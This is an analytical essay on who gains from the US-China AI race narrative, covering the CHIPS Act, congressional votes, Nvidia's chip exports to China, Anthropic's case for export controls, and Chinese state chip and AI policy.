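The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 shows that a hard line on China can help hold a coalition together, but only to a point. In 2020, two bipartisan pairs of senators proposed the bills that grew into the act. John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Warner of Virginia wanted subsidies for chip factories. Chuck Schumer of New York and Todd Young of Indiana wanted $100 billion for research in fields such as AI. Texas and New York both had chip factories, and every state had universities that would welcome research money.

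The senators had a serious case for subsidizing American chipmaking, because Taiwan made nearly all of the world's most advanced chips and China might invade it. This gave conservatives who normally disliked subsidies a respectable reason to vote for them, and Democrats who already liked industrial policy gained Republican votes for it. In June 2021 the Senate passed a large combined bill by 68 to 32.

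Not every conservative was persuaded. Walter Lohman, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought the bill contained sensible measures on China, but in *House of Representatives Goes Fishing on China* (Lohman, 2021) he called the chip money a bailout for an industry that did not need one. On the left, Sanders also opposed the money as a gift to profitable companies. They had a point, since chip makers would have built some of the factories without help.

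House Democrats then wrote their own version, which included climate aid and help for workers displaced by trade. Only one House Republican voted for it in February 2022. In June, Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, threatened to block any joint bill as long as Democrats were planning to pass a separate tax and climate law without Republican votes. He evidently thought stopping that law was more urgent than countering China.

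On 27 July, when a separate tax and climate bill seemed to have failed, the Senate passed a slimmer chip bill by 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. A few hours later, Schumer announced that the tax and climate bill had been revived. House Republican leaders urged their members to vote against the chip bill, and 187 of the 211 Republicans did so the next day, but it passed because the Democrats had a majority.

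The final act provided $52 billion for the chip industry, mostly for factories. Companies that took the grants had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The act also authorised about $170 billion for science, but an authorisation only limits what Congress can provide later. For 2024, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, but Congress provided only about $9 billion.

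### What else each party gets

As Axios wrote after a Washington conference in 2025, the race with China has become "an all-purpose card" for justifying almost any AI policy. Republicans have used it to argue for lighter regulation and more fossil fuel. Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules, and in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify where coal plants could power AI data centres.

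Democrats have used competition with China to defend public investment. CSIS notes that the Inflation Reduction Act, the tax and climate law that upset House Republicans, was partly an attempt to rely less on Chinese suppliers. It subsidized American batteries and solar panels. Worry about China's growing electricity supply can therefore be a reason for Republicans to support coal and for Democrats to support solar power.

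A hard line on China also gives both parties a tough record on trade. Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in his first term. Biden kept most of them and in 2024 raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. Hardly any of those cars were on sale in America, so the increase cost American drivers little in the short run. It was also popular with car workers in Michigan, a state both parties wanted to win.

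Research on voting records shows that local economic interests influence how members vote on trade. In *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* (2015), James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall compared House members whose districts had suffered more or less from Chinese imports. Members from the harder-hit districts became more protectionist on trade bills but did not change their votes on other subjects, which suggests that members respond fairly precisely to what hurts their constituents. The finding is less informative about AI, because Congress has held few votes on it and the harm from Chinese competition is harder to tie to particular districts.

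### What senators heard about AI

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how legislators and witnesses talked about AI in six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then grouped statements, usually about three lines long, by theme and noted what the speakers took for granted about AI.

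Leach found three common themes: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the third theme AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven" approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China wanted AI to reinforce Communist Party values and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy.

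Leach argues that senators adopted this way of thinking after industry witnesses laid it out. Her examples don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Gupta testified at the fifth, almost a year later. Coons could have got the idea from earlier lobbying, his work on the Foreign Relations Committee, or reading about China.

Leach also does not report how often each theme came up, and her theme of AI nationalism is broad enough to include Sam Altman's plea not to burden small companies, which was not about China. She shows that senators and executives shared a vocabulary, but not how much it affected policy. Taking a hard line on China did not make the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, unwilling to regulate American companies. In September 2023 they proposed that developers of advanced AI should need a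 licence, and they also wanted to limit technology exports to China.

### Where the agreement ends

Members of Congress who agree about China still disagree about selling it chips. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Coons argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. The Republican senator Jim Banks also urged caution. In 2025, Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren had supported a proposal to require chip makers to serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress dropped it from the defence bill. On chip sales, some Republicans were closer to the Democrats than to Trump's advisers, who wanted to sell China more.

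The sharpest disagreement came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed that companies slow AI development and the other leading laboratories endorsed the idea. On 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act to slow development.

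A year earlier many Republicans had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, also because of China. The two positions are consistent, since both leave companies freer. But Johnson added that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. If American laboratories stopped work for six months, China would gain six months whether Congress or the companies made the decision. Johnson could reply that a company can reverse its decision in a day, while a law might take months to repeal. This is a good reason to make such a law expire quickly or let the president suspend it, but not to reject every law.

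Not all Republicans agreed with Johnson. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee and a critic of data-centre expansion, wanted safeguards for children and workers as well as an American victory, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) argues in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that both sides really wanted to contain China. Qi ignores the safety concerns behind the call for a slowdown, but Amodei did also want tighter chip controls.

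### Votes or briefings

Legislators may take a hard line because they know more about China than voters do. Members receive classified briefings, and China has done much that would warrant them, including hacking American telephone companies, which officials disclosed in 2024. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations* (Chivvis and Miller, 2023), from the Carnegie Endowment, credits Congress with doing a great deal for national security but warns that it may go too far and cause a damaging escalation.

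Congress's suspicion of China is also older than the AI race. The Hoover Institution's *Congress* describes how concern about Taiwan, Tibet and human rights led legislators to restrain earlier presidents who wanted closer relations. They did so even when the public was friendlier to China. In 2011, about half of Americans had a favourable view of the country.

The TikTok law is the best recent evidence for the influence of briefings. In March 2024, members of a House committee heard classified evidence and then approved the bill by 50 votes to 0, even as TikTok users flooded their offices with angry calls. The Supreme Court later upheld the law unanimously without relying on classified evidence, so the public case was reasonably strong too. But when Trump declined to enforce the law for a year, Congress did nothing to make him. To force him, members who had considered the app an urgent danger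 would have had to confront its users again, and Republicans would also have had to confront their own president.

Officials can also use briefings to win votes in Congress. The Biden administration badly wanted the CHIPS Act to pass, and it gave senators a classified briefing on chips two weeks before they voted on it. The information may have been accurate, but officials chose what to present and when.

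Votes that members cast against their own interests are better evidence of their beliefs than speeches are. If briefings drive the hard line, members of the intelligence committees should be more willing than similar colleagues to vote against the interests of employers in their districts. If elections drive it, members should soften after deciding to retire. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House's special committee on China, remained a hawk after leaving Congress in April 2024, which supports the first explanation. But he joined Palantir a few months later, so he still had something to gain from alarm about China.

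Democratic voters have become noticeably less hostile to China since 2024, but Democratic senators such as Coons and Warren still opposed selling it advanced chips. Briefings may have influenced them, or they may have wanted to accuse Trump of weakness. Their motives would be easier to judge if a Democratic president wanted to sell the chips.

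## Who gains from playing the rivalry down, and the fight over chip exports

Some American companies make more money when officials worry less about China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, earned $25 billion from Chinese customers in the year to January 2025, or 19% of its revenue. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, spent his last years in the job trying to keep the Chinese market open to its chips, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers and sells no chips, was trying to close it.

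### Nvidia's Chinese revenue, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Officials wanted to slow China's most advanced AI and its military uses. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that met the limits. When officials tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which does far less arithmetic per second than its best chips but has enough fast memory to run trained models well.

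The redesigns sold well. According to *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's accounts, revenue from companies headquartered in China doubled from $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 to $25 billion the year after. Nvidia's total revenue also roughly doubled, so the tighter limits hardly changed China's share of it.

The next restriction cost Nvidia more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and the leaders of the House's China committee asked Trump to consider restricting the H20 as well. On 9 April officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and materials it had agreed to buy, because few other customers wanted a chip weakened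 for China.

Huang took his case to Trump in person, and in July the administration agreed to license the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump got Nvidia to promise the government 15% of the sales. But Beijing questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The new licences brought Nvidia only about $60 million in revenue, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

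Nvidia still earned $19.7 billion, or 9% of its revenue, from customers headquartered in China in the year to January 2026. H20 sales in China were less than $5 billion of that. The rest came from other products, such as gaming cards, and probably from chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero, but that figure excluded any chips Chinese companies bought for use abroad.

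### Huang on who will win

On 5 November 2025 Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". He contrasted China's cheap electricity with Western cynicism and possible new rules in American states. Within hours Nvidia posted a correction in which Huang described China as "nanoseconds behind America" and said it was vital that America win by racing ahead and attracting developers worldwide.

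Both statements suited Nvidia. If China is about to win, or is only nanoseconds behind, export controls have cost Nvidia billions without achieving much. If America wins by attracting developers, Nvidia has to sell chips in China, where Huang says about half of the world's AI researchers work. In August 2025, while Nvidia was asking to sell a modified Blackwell to China, he also said of the company's newest chips, "The AI race is on, and Blackwell is the platform at its center" (Fortune, 2025).

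Huang describes the race as a contest over whose chips and software other people build on. Most AI programmers use Nvidia's software tools, and moving their work to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese programmers have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's tools, and Huawei can then sell its chips and tools abroad. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

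This is a coherent form of the weak race claim, and David Sacks made much the same argument from the White House. But selling Alibaba a chip helps it build better AI while also keeping its programmers on American software. Which effect matters more depends largely on what AI will soon be able to do. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would gladly give up some customers to delay a rival, but someone who expects an ordinary computing market would not. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the weak claim to the strong one.

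Huang also played down the military danger. He told CNN in July 2025 that China's army would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. His point is sensible for weapons in the field, but an army can still use the chips to design weapons or plan cyberattacks. In 2024, Reuters reviewed tender documents showing that Chinese military institutes had bought small numbers of Nvidia chips after the ban.

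### Toolmakers, cloud companies and start-ups

Makers of chip-making machines depended on China even more than Nvidia did. In 2024, China accounted for 36% of sales at the Dutch company ASML and 37% at the American company Applied Materials. Some of these sales came from Chinese factories buying machines early for fear that the controls would cut off their access. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that year that the restrictions looked more and more "economically motivated". He may have been right, but ASML had about €10 billion a year in sales to China at stake.

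In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, expected the rule to reduce its sales by $600 million over the following year. Washington suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a truce with Beijing. The equipment makers got what they wanted, but China had also demanded the suspension.

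The technology industry as a whole opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office in January 2025. The rule would have sorted every country into tiers for licensing advanced chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, warned that it would hand foreign markets to America's competitors. Brad Smith of Microsoft called it a gift to China's AI industry, because friendly countries that could not get enough American chips would look elsewhere. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

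Cloud companies oppose controls less consistently than Nvidia does. Amazon and Microsoft had opposed a rule that limited where they could build data centres, but late in 2025 they supported the failed proposal to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, which Nvidia fought. The proposal would have moved both companies up the queue for chips. Competition with China was an argument both for opposing the earlier rule and for supporting the proposal.

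Start-ups have a different interest, because many of them use Chinese models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of the start-ups he saw using open models used Chinese ones. Larger companies use them too. In October 2025, Brian Chesky of Airbnb said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he found good, fast and cheap.

Suppose a start-up pays Anthropic $1 million a year and could run a Chinese open model on rented American computers for $200,000. Once the Chinese model is good enough, the start-up can save $800,000 a year by switching, and Anthropic loses the customer. If chip controls set the Chinese developer back by a year, Anthropic keeps the customer for another year and the start-up misses out on a year of savings.

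Andreessen Horowitz funds a super PAC that warns of Chinese superiority in AI, and it also owns shares in companies that save money by using Chinese AI. The firm gains from alarm about China if that alarm leads to lighter regulation in the United States, but it would lose if the alarm led to a ban on Chinese models.

### Anthropic's case for controls

Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, two days after Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because of DeepSeek's success. Many investors had concluded that AI no longer needed so many chips. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling for years, and that companies always spent the savings on better models. He expected that AI better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would require millions of chips and might arrive by 2026 or 2027.

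Amodei wrote that America and China would both have such AI if China could get millions of chips. If it could not, America and its allies might take a lasting lead, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development. This is the strong race claim, with chips as the deciding factor. Amodei also thought the government should ban exports of the H20, which Trump restricted less than three months later.

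Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the 2022 controls in Biden's White House, put Anthropic's case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Apparently answering Lutnick, he said the only addiction Beijing would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He asked senators to resist sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip much more powerful than the H20.

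Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the month Trump visited Beijing, describes two futures. In one, America tightens its controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does not, and China stays a few months behind, adopts AI faster and sells it cheaply around the world. Anthropic says in the paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But the paper also implies that one side can settle the contest by acting this year, which is very like a finish line. It calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and expects an advantage in computing power to grow into a durable lead in AI.

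The paper also gives a reason for export controls that does not depend on beating China. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A long American lead would leave more time for testing and regulation. But American companies might not use the time this way, because they would still be racing each other.

### How good are Chinese chips?

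Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about the strength of China's chipmakers, and each company's view supports its position on export controls. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Huawei a formidable competitor, which implies that the controls are futile. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which implies that the controls work.

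The production figures support Anthropic's argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's argument, since his department relaxed the controls soon afterwards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But Huang's warning is about what Huawei will be selling in ten years, and production in 2026 cannot settle that. Chinese chipmakers have certainly gained customers because of the controls.

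Anthropic has more trouble explaining why Chinese models have stayed so close. Its 2026 paper credits Chinese researchers' talent but attributes most of their progress to smuggled chips, rented computers outside China and "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and trains its own model on them. This explanation makes the value of controls hard to test, because China falling behind would mean that they work, while China keeping up would mean only that they have loopholes. The loopholes are real, though. In May 2025 Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales" accounts of smuggling that Anthropic had cited, but federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

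### What Anthropic stands to gain

All three policies Anthropic requests in the paper would help its business. Tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Action against distillation would protect its models from copying. Government promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers. In the future that Anthropic prefers, Chinese AI companies compete for market share only in a small group of autocracies. Anthropic also buys enormous amounts of computing power, so while chips are scarce, it benefits if fewer go to China.

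Amodei anticipated the objection in his 2025 essay. He wrote that controls were not a way to avoid competition with China, since American companies would still need better models to prevail. He also thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were greatly overstated. Anthropic has given up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies.

OpenAI and Google compete with the same Chinese models but have campaigned much less for chip controls, which is a better reason to doubt that profit fully explains Anthropic's campaign. OpenAI put more effort into securing electricity and cheap credit. The campaign also puts Anthropic at odds with Nvidia, a supplier and shareholder that agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months after that agreement, Amodei compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.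 But such frankness may also help Anthropic win customers and recruits, since it has built its reputation on taking AI's dangers seriously.

### The H200, from permission to halt

On 8 December 2025, six days after Chhabra's testimony, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Huang had spent months lobbying for this. Sacks also supported the sales as a way to compete with Huawei, while Anthropic and members of Congress from both parties opposed them. The Commerce Department began to consider applications one by one in January and issued the first licences in February.

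The government also took a share of these sales, which gave it its own reason to think the chips were safe to sell. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government instead charged a 25% import tariff when the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, passed through the United States for a required inspection. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would come to about $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at close to their sale price.

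Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia had earned nothing from the licences by late April 2026. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

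Beijing's refusal weakens the arguments on both sides. Huang and Lutnick wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, which cannot work if the Chinese government turns the chips away. The refusal also fits poorly with the strong race claim, because a government racing to build AGI would hardly leave 600,000 of the best chips it could legally buy in a warehouse. Beijing could still be accepting a few years of slower progress to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

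In July 2026 legislators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales. By September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

Nvidia's position worsened in November. Democrats, many of whom opposed the H200 sales, had just won both houses of Congress. On 12 November Huang resigned after reports about his private life, including an alleged relationship with the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials are investigating Megaspeed over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says he is committed to America's national security. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export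 controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) argues that the real cause of the uproar was security officials' anger at the softening of controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, responded to the resignation by calling for new export-control law in the defence bill.

Days later the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of American chips through data centres in other countries. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a higher risk of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November without the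 usual prior comment period.

Anthropic had asked in May for this loophole to be closed, but so had many members of Congress, and the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. Officials were already working on the rule in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, so it was not simply a reaction to Huang's resignation. In an unusual press release, BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, seemed anxious to attribute the policy to others, describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

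On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's critics had not won the ban they wanted, since H200 sales were still legal with a licence in early December, but the halt had much the same effect for the moment.

### Sceptics with little to sell

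Many people who play the rivalry down have no chips or models to sell, but those who work for cooperation between American and Chinese scientists have a professional interest, since their meetings and research are easier to fund if agreement seems possible. They argue that export controls and talk of victory make Beijing less willing to discuss AI safety. Anthropic argues instead that China will negotiate more seriously when it is well behind.

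Both sides can cite evidence from recent talks. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which shows that it will hold up safety talks because of other disputes. But that November, two years after Washington imposed the chip controls, Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The controls did not prevent that agreement, though it was modest and required little of either country.

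Opponents of data centres gain when people doubt the race, because developers cite the race to justify building. Their interest is often financial too. The owners of 300 village homes that might each lose $20,000 in value have far more reason to attend a hearing than the four million households that each paid $50 for Halden's grid connection. Olson's logic here favours the villagers. They may exaggerate the noise or the water use, but they can object to both without having an opinion about China.

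Scholars of China need visas, archives and people willing to talk, and the Chinese government can withhold all of these. In 2021 it sanctioned MERICS, a Berlin research institute, and several European academics. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 China scholars for a study published in 2020. About 9% said the authorities had taken them "for tea", a euphemism for interrogation, within the past decade. Among those who used archives, 26% had been refused access. Around 70% agreed that self-censorship was a concern in their field.

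That is a good reason to check whether a scholar who plays the rivalry down depends on access to China, but access also brings knowledge. Someone who has interviewed engineers in Hangzhou may doubt the strong race claim because of what they told her. Analysts in Washington who need a security clearance have the opposite incentive, because close contacts in China can make a clearance harder to get. Researchers of Chinese origin in America have another reason to dislike alarm about China, since the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated many academics between 2018 and 2022 and often failed to prove its cases.

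Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose argument that China is not racing to AGI appears throughout this debate, has a stake of this kind. In 2020 he wrote a paper on cooperation in AI governance with several co-authors, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But his case rests mainly on public Chinese plans and budgets, so a critic who suspects him of protecting his contacts can check the documents.

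## Who gains from the race story inside China

Chinese officials reject talk of a race when they address foreigners, but at home they spend heavily on catching up with America. When a reporter asked about the global AI race on 5 June 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). Three months earlier, China's legislature had approved a five-year plan that called on the country to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

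### Cooperation abroad, self-reliance at home

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, that China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" in AI, Business Recorder reported. He promised help with government procurement, research and training. The state newspaper China Daily described the aim as a "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge" in *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025).

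The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025) contains both the cooperative and competitive messages. Officials call AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and promise to help poorer countries develop it. They also set two targets that China could meet without outperforming any other country: new smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 70% penetration in China by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with the help of state investment and procurement.

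The five-year plan of March 2026 is more combative. One section of EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is headed "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies" and promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. The plan also calls for the state to buy more Chinese inventions. Of the plan's proposals, very large computing clusters would matter most in a race to AGI, but it proposes only feasibility studies for them.

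Xi gave foreign delegates in Shanghai a gentler message that July. His *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) was about promoting AI "for the positive, for good and for humanity". Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports that another foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI in August. He was answering a question about American plans to tell members of a US-backed AI partnership that they could not join competing groups.

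The two messages are compatible, because a government can want its own chips without believing that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. Chinese planners in effect make the weak race claim at home. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals and laboratories, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*).

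The cooperative message serves Chinese interests too. If AI is a public good, American chip controls look like hoarding, and other countries have less reason to exclude Chinese suppliers. Mao's rejection of the race therefore deserves as much scrutiny as Chris Lehane's enthusiasm for it.

The story that brings in money inside China is mostly that Washington is trying to hold China back, so China must make its own technology. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that China's high-tech ambitions are decades old. By 2014 the government already wanted to lead the world in chips by 2030. But Chan says the American controls pushed these efforts "into high gear".

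### Chipmakers and the customers who pay for them

Chinese chipmakers have gained most clearly. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips before 2023. Chan reports that domestic companies had 41% by 2025, and that Huawei made about half of those sales. Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, took in 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025, roughly 44 times as much as a year earlier.

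The companies' forecasts are less certain. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. The US government had estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because they can't buy the best chipmaking machines.

Investors have put money into the prospect of Chinese self-reliance in chips well before it has produced profits. Moore Threads, a loss-making chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) in Shanghai in December 2025. Its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day of trading.

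Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Huawei and Cambricon earn extra profit from this restriction to the extent that customers would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, and some clearly would have. According to the *Financial Times*, DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

Huawei gains customers when Beijing is alarmed about the AI race, but it risks more restrictions when Washington is. In June 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told People's Daily that Americans had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. He may simply have been giving an accurate assessment. Meanwhile, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted US export controls relaxed, was telling Americans that Huawei was formidable.

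### Provinces, ministries and state funds

After Xi's speech to the Politburo, provincial leaders across China quickly and publicly declared their support, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. They had practical reasons. CRS's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that industries named in a five-year plan receive preferential finance and other help. An official who attracts an AI project can show Beijing both loyalty and growth.

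In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Suppose a data centre would pay 100 million yuan a year for power with Nvidia chips, and 140 million with Chinese chips because they need 40% more electricity for the same work. If the province pays half the larger bill, the operator pays 70 million and saves 30 million a year on power by using Chinese chips. A chipmaker such as Huawei also gains a customer, and the governor gains a project. Local taxpayers pay the other 70 million.

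Not all of these projects are useful. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. At least 150 were running by the end of 2024, and Chinese news outlets estimated that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

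Announced sums can be far larger than the amount spent. A chip factory in Wuhan, backed by a district government, was supposed to cost 128 billion yuan. Local officials counted 15.3 billion yuan of investment by the end of 2019, and the project collapsed the next year without producing chips commercially. Even so, builders and suppliers received much of the 15.3 billion yuan, which was worth more than $2 billion.

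Chan mentions a $138 billion venture capital fund, but that figure is the trillion yuan that officials hope to raise over 20 years, largely from local governments and private investors. The central government contributed 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion, when the fund opened in December 2025. AI companies will also share the fund with firms in fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing.

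The third phase of the state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has had a registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) since May 2024. Registered capital is money the owners have promised and have several years to pay in. By early 2025 the fund had committed about 164 billion yuan to two smaller funds, which then had to choose companies to invest in before any chipmaker could receive that money.

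The officials who run such funds gain influence once they have capital to allocate, as William Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy would predict. Some may also have gained illegally. In 2022 the party's anti-corruption body announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, who had run the Big Fund.

### AI companies and their investors

Two Chinese AI developers went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million on 8 January, and MiniMax raised about $620 million the next day. Both needed the money. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million.

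American hostility may have helped Zhipu find investors. The US government put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and that June OpenAI described it as part of a Chinese effort to win government customers in developing countries. This was good publicity for a company that sells AI to Chinese state bodies, because it suggested that Zhipu was capable enough to worry the Americans and could help its customers stop depending on American technology.

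But investors in the Zhipu and MiniMax listings apparently cared more about finding customers than about beating America. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose 13%, even though MiniMax fitted the story of national self-reliance less well. It earned most of its revenue abroad, from products such as a companion chatbot.

A founder who becomes a symbol of national progress may find it easier to raise money in China but harder to attend conferences in the United States. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling there, partly because officials feared they would reveal secrets.

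### Security agencies

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he put political and social stability first and did not mention human extinction. He warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and AI-written posts to spread rumours, according to 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial website. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attackers could soon find software flaws in bulk. He also complained that certain countries restrict technology exports in the name of national security.

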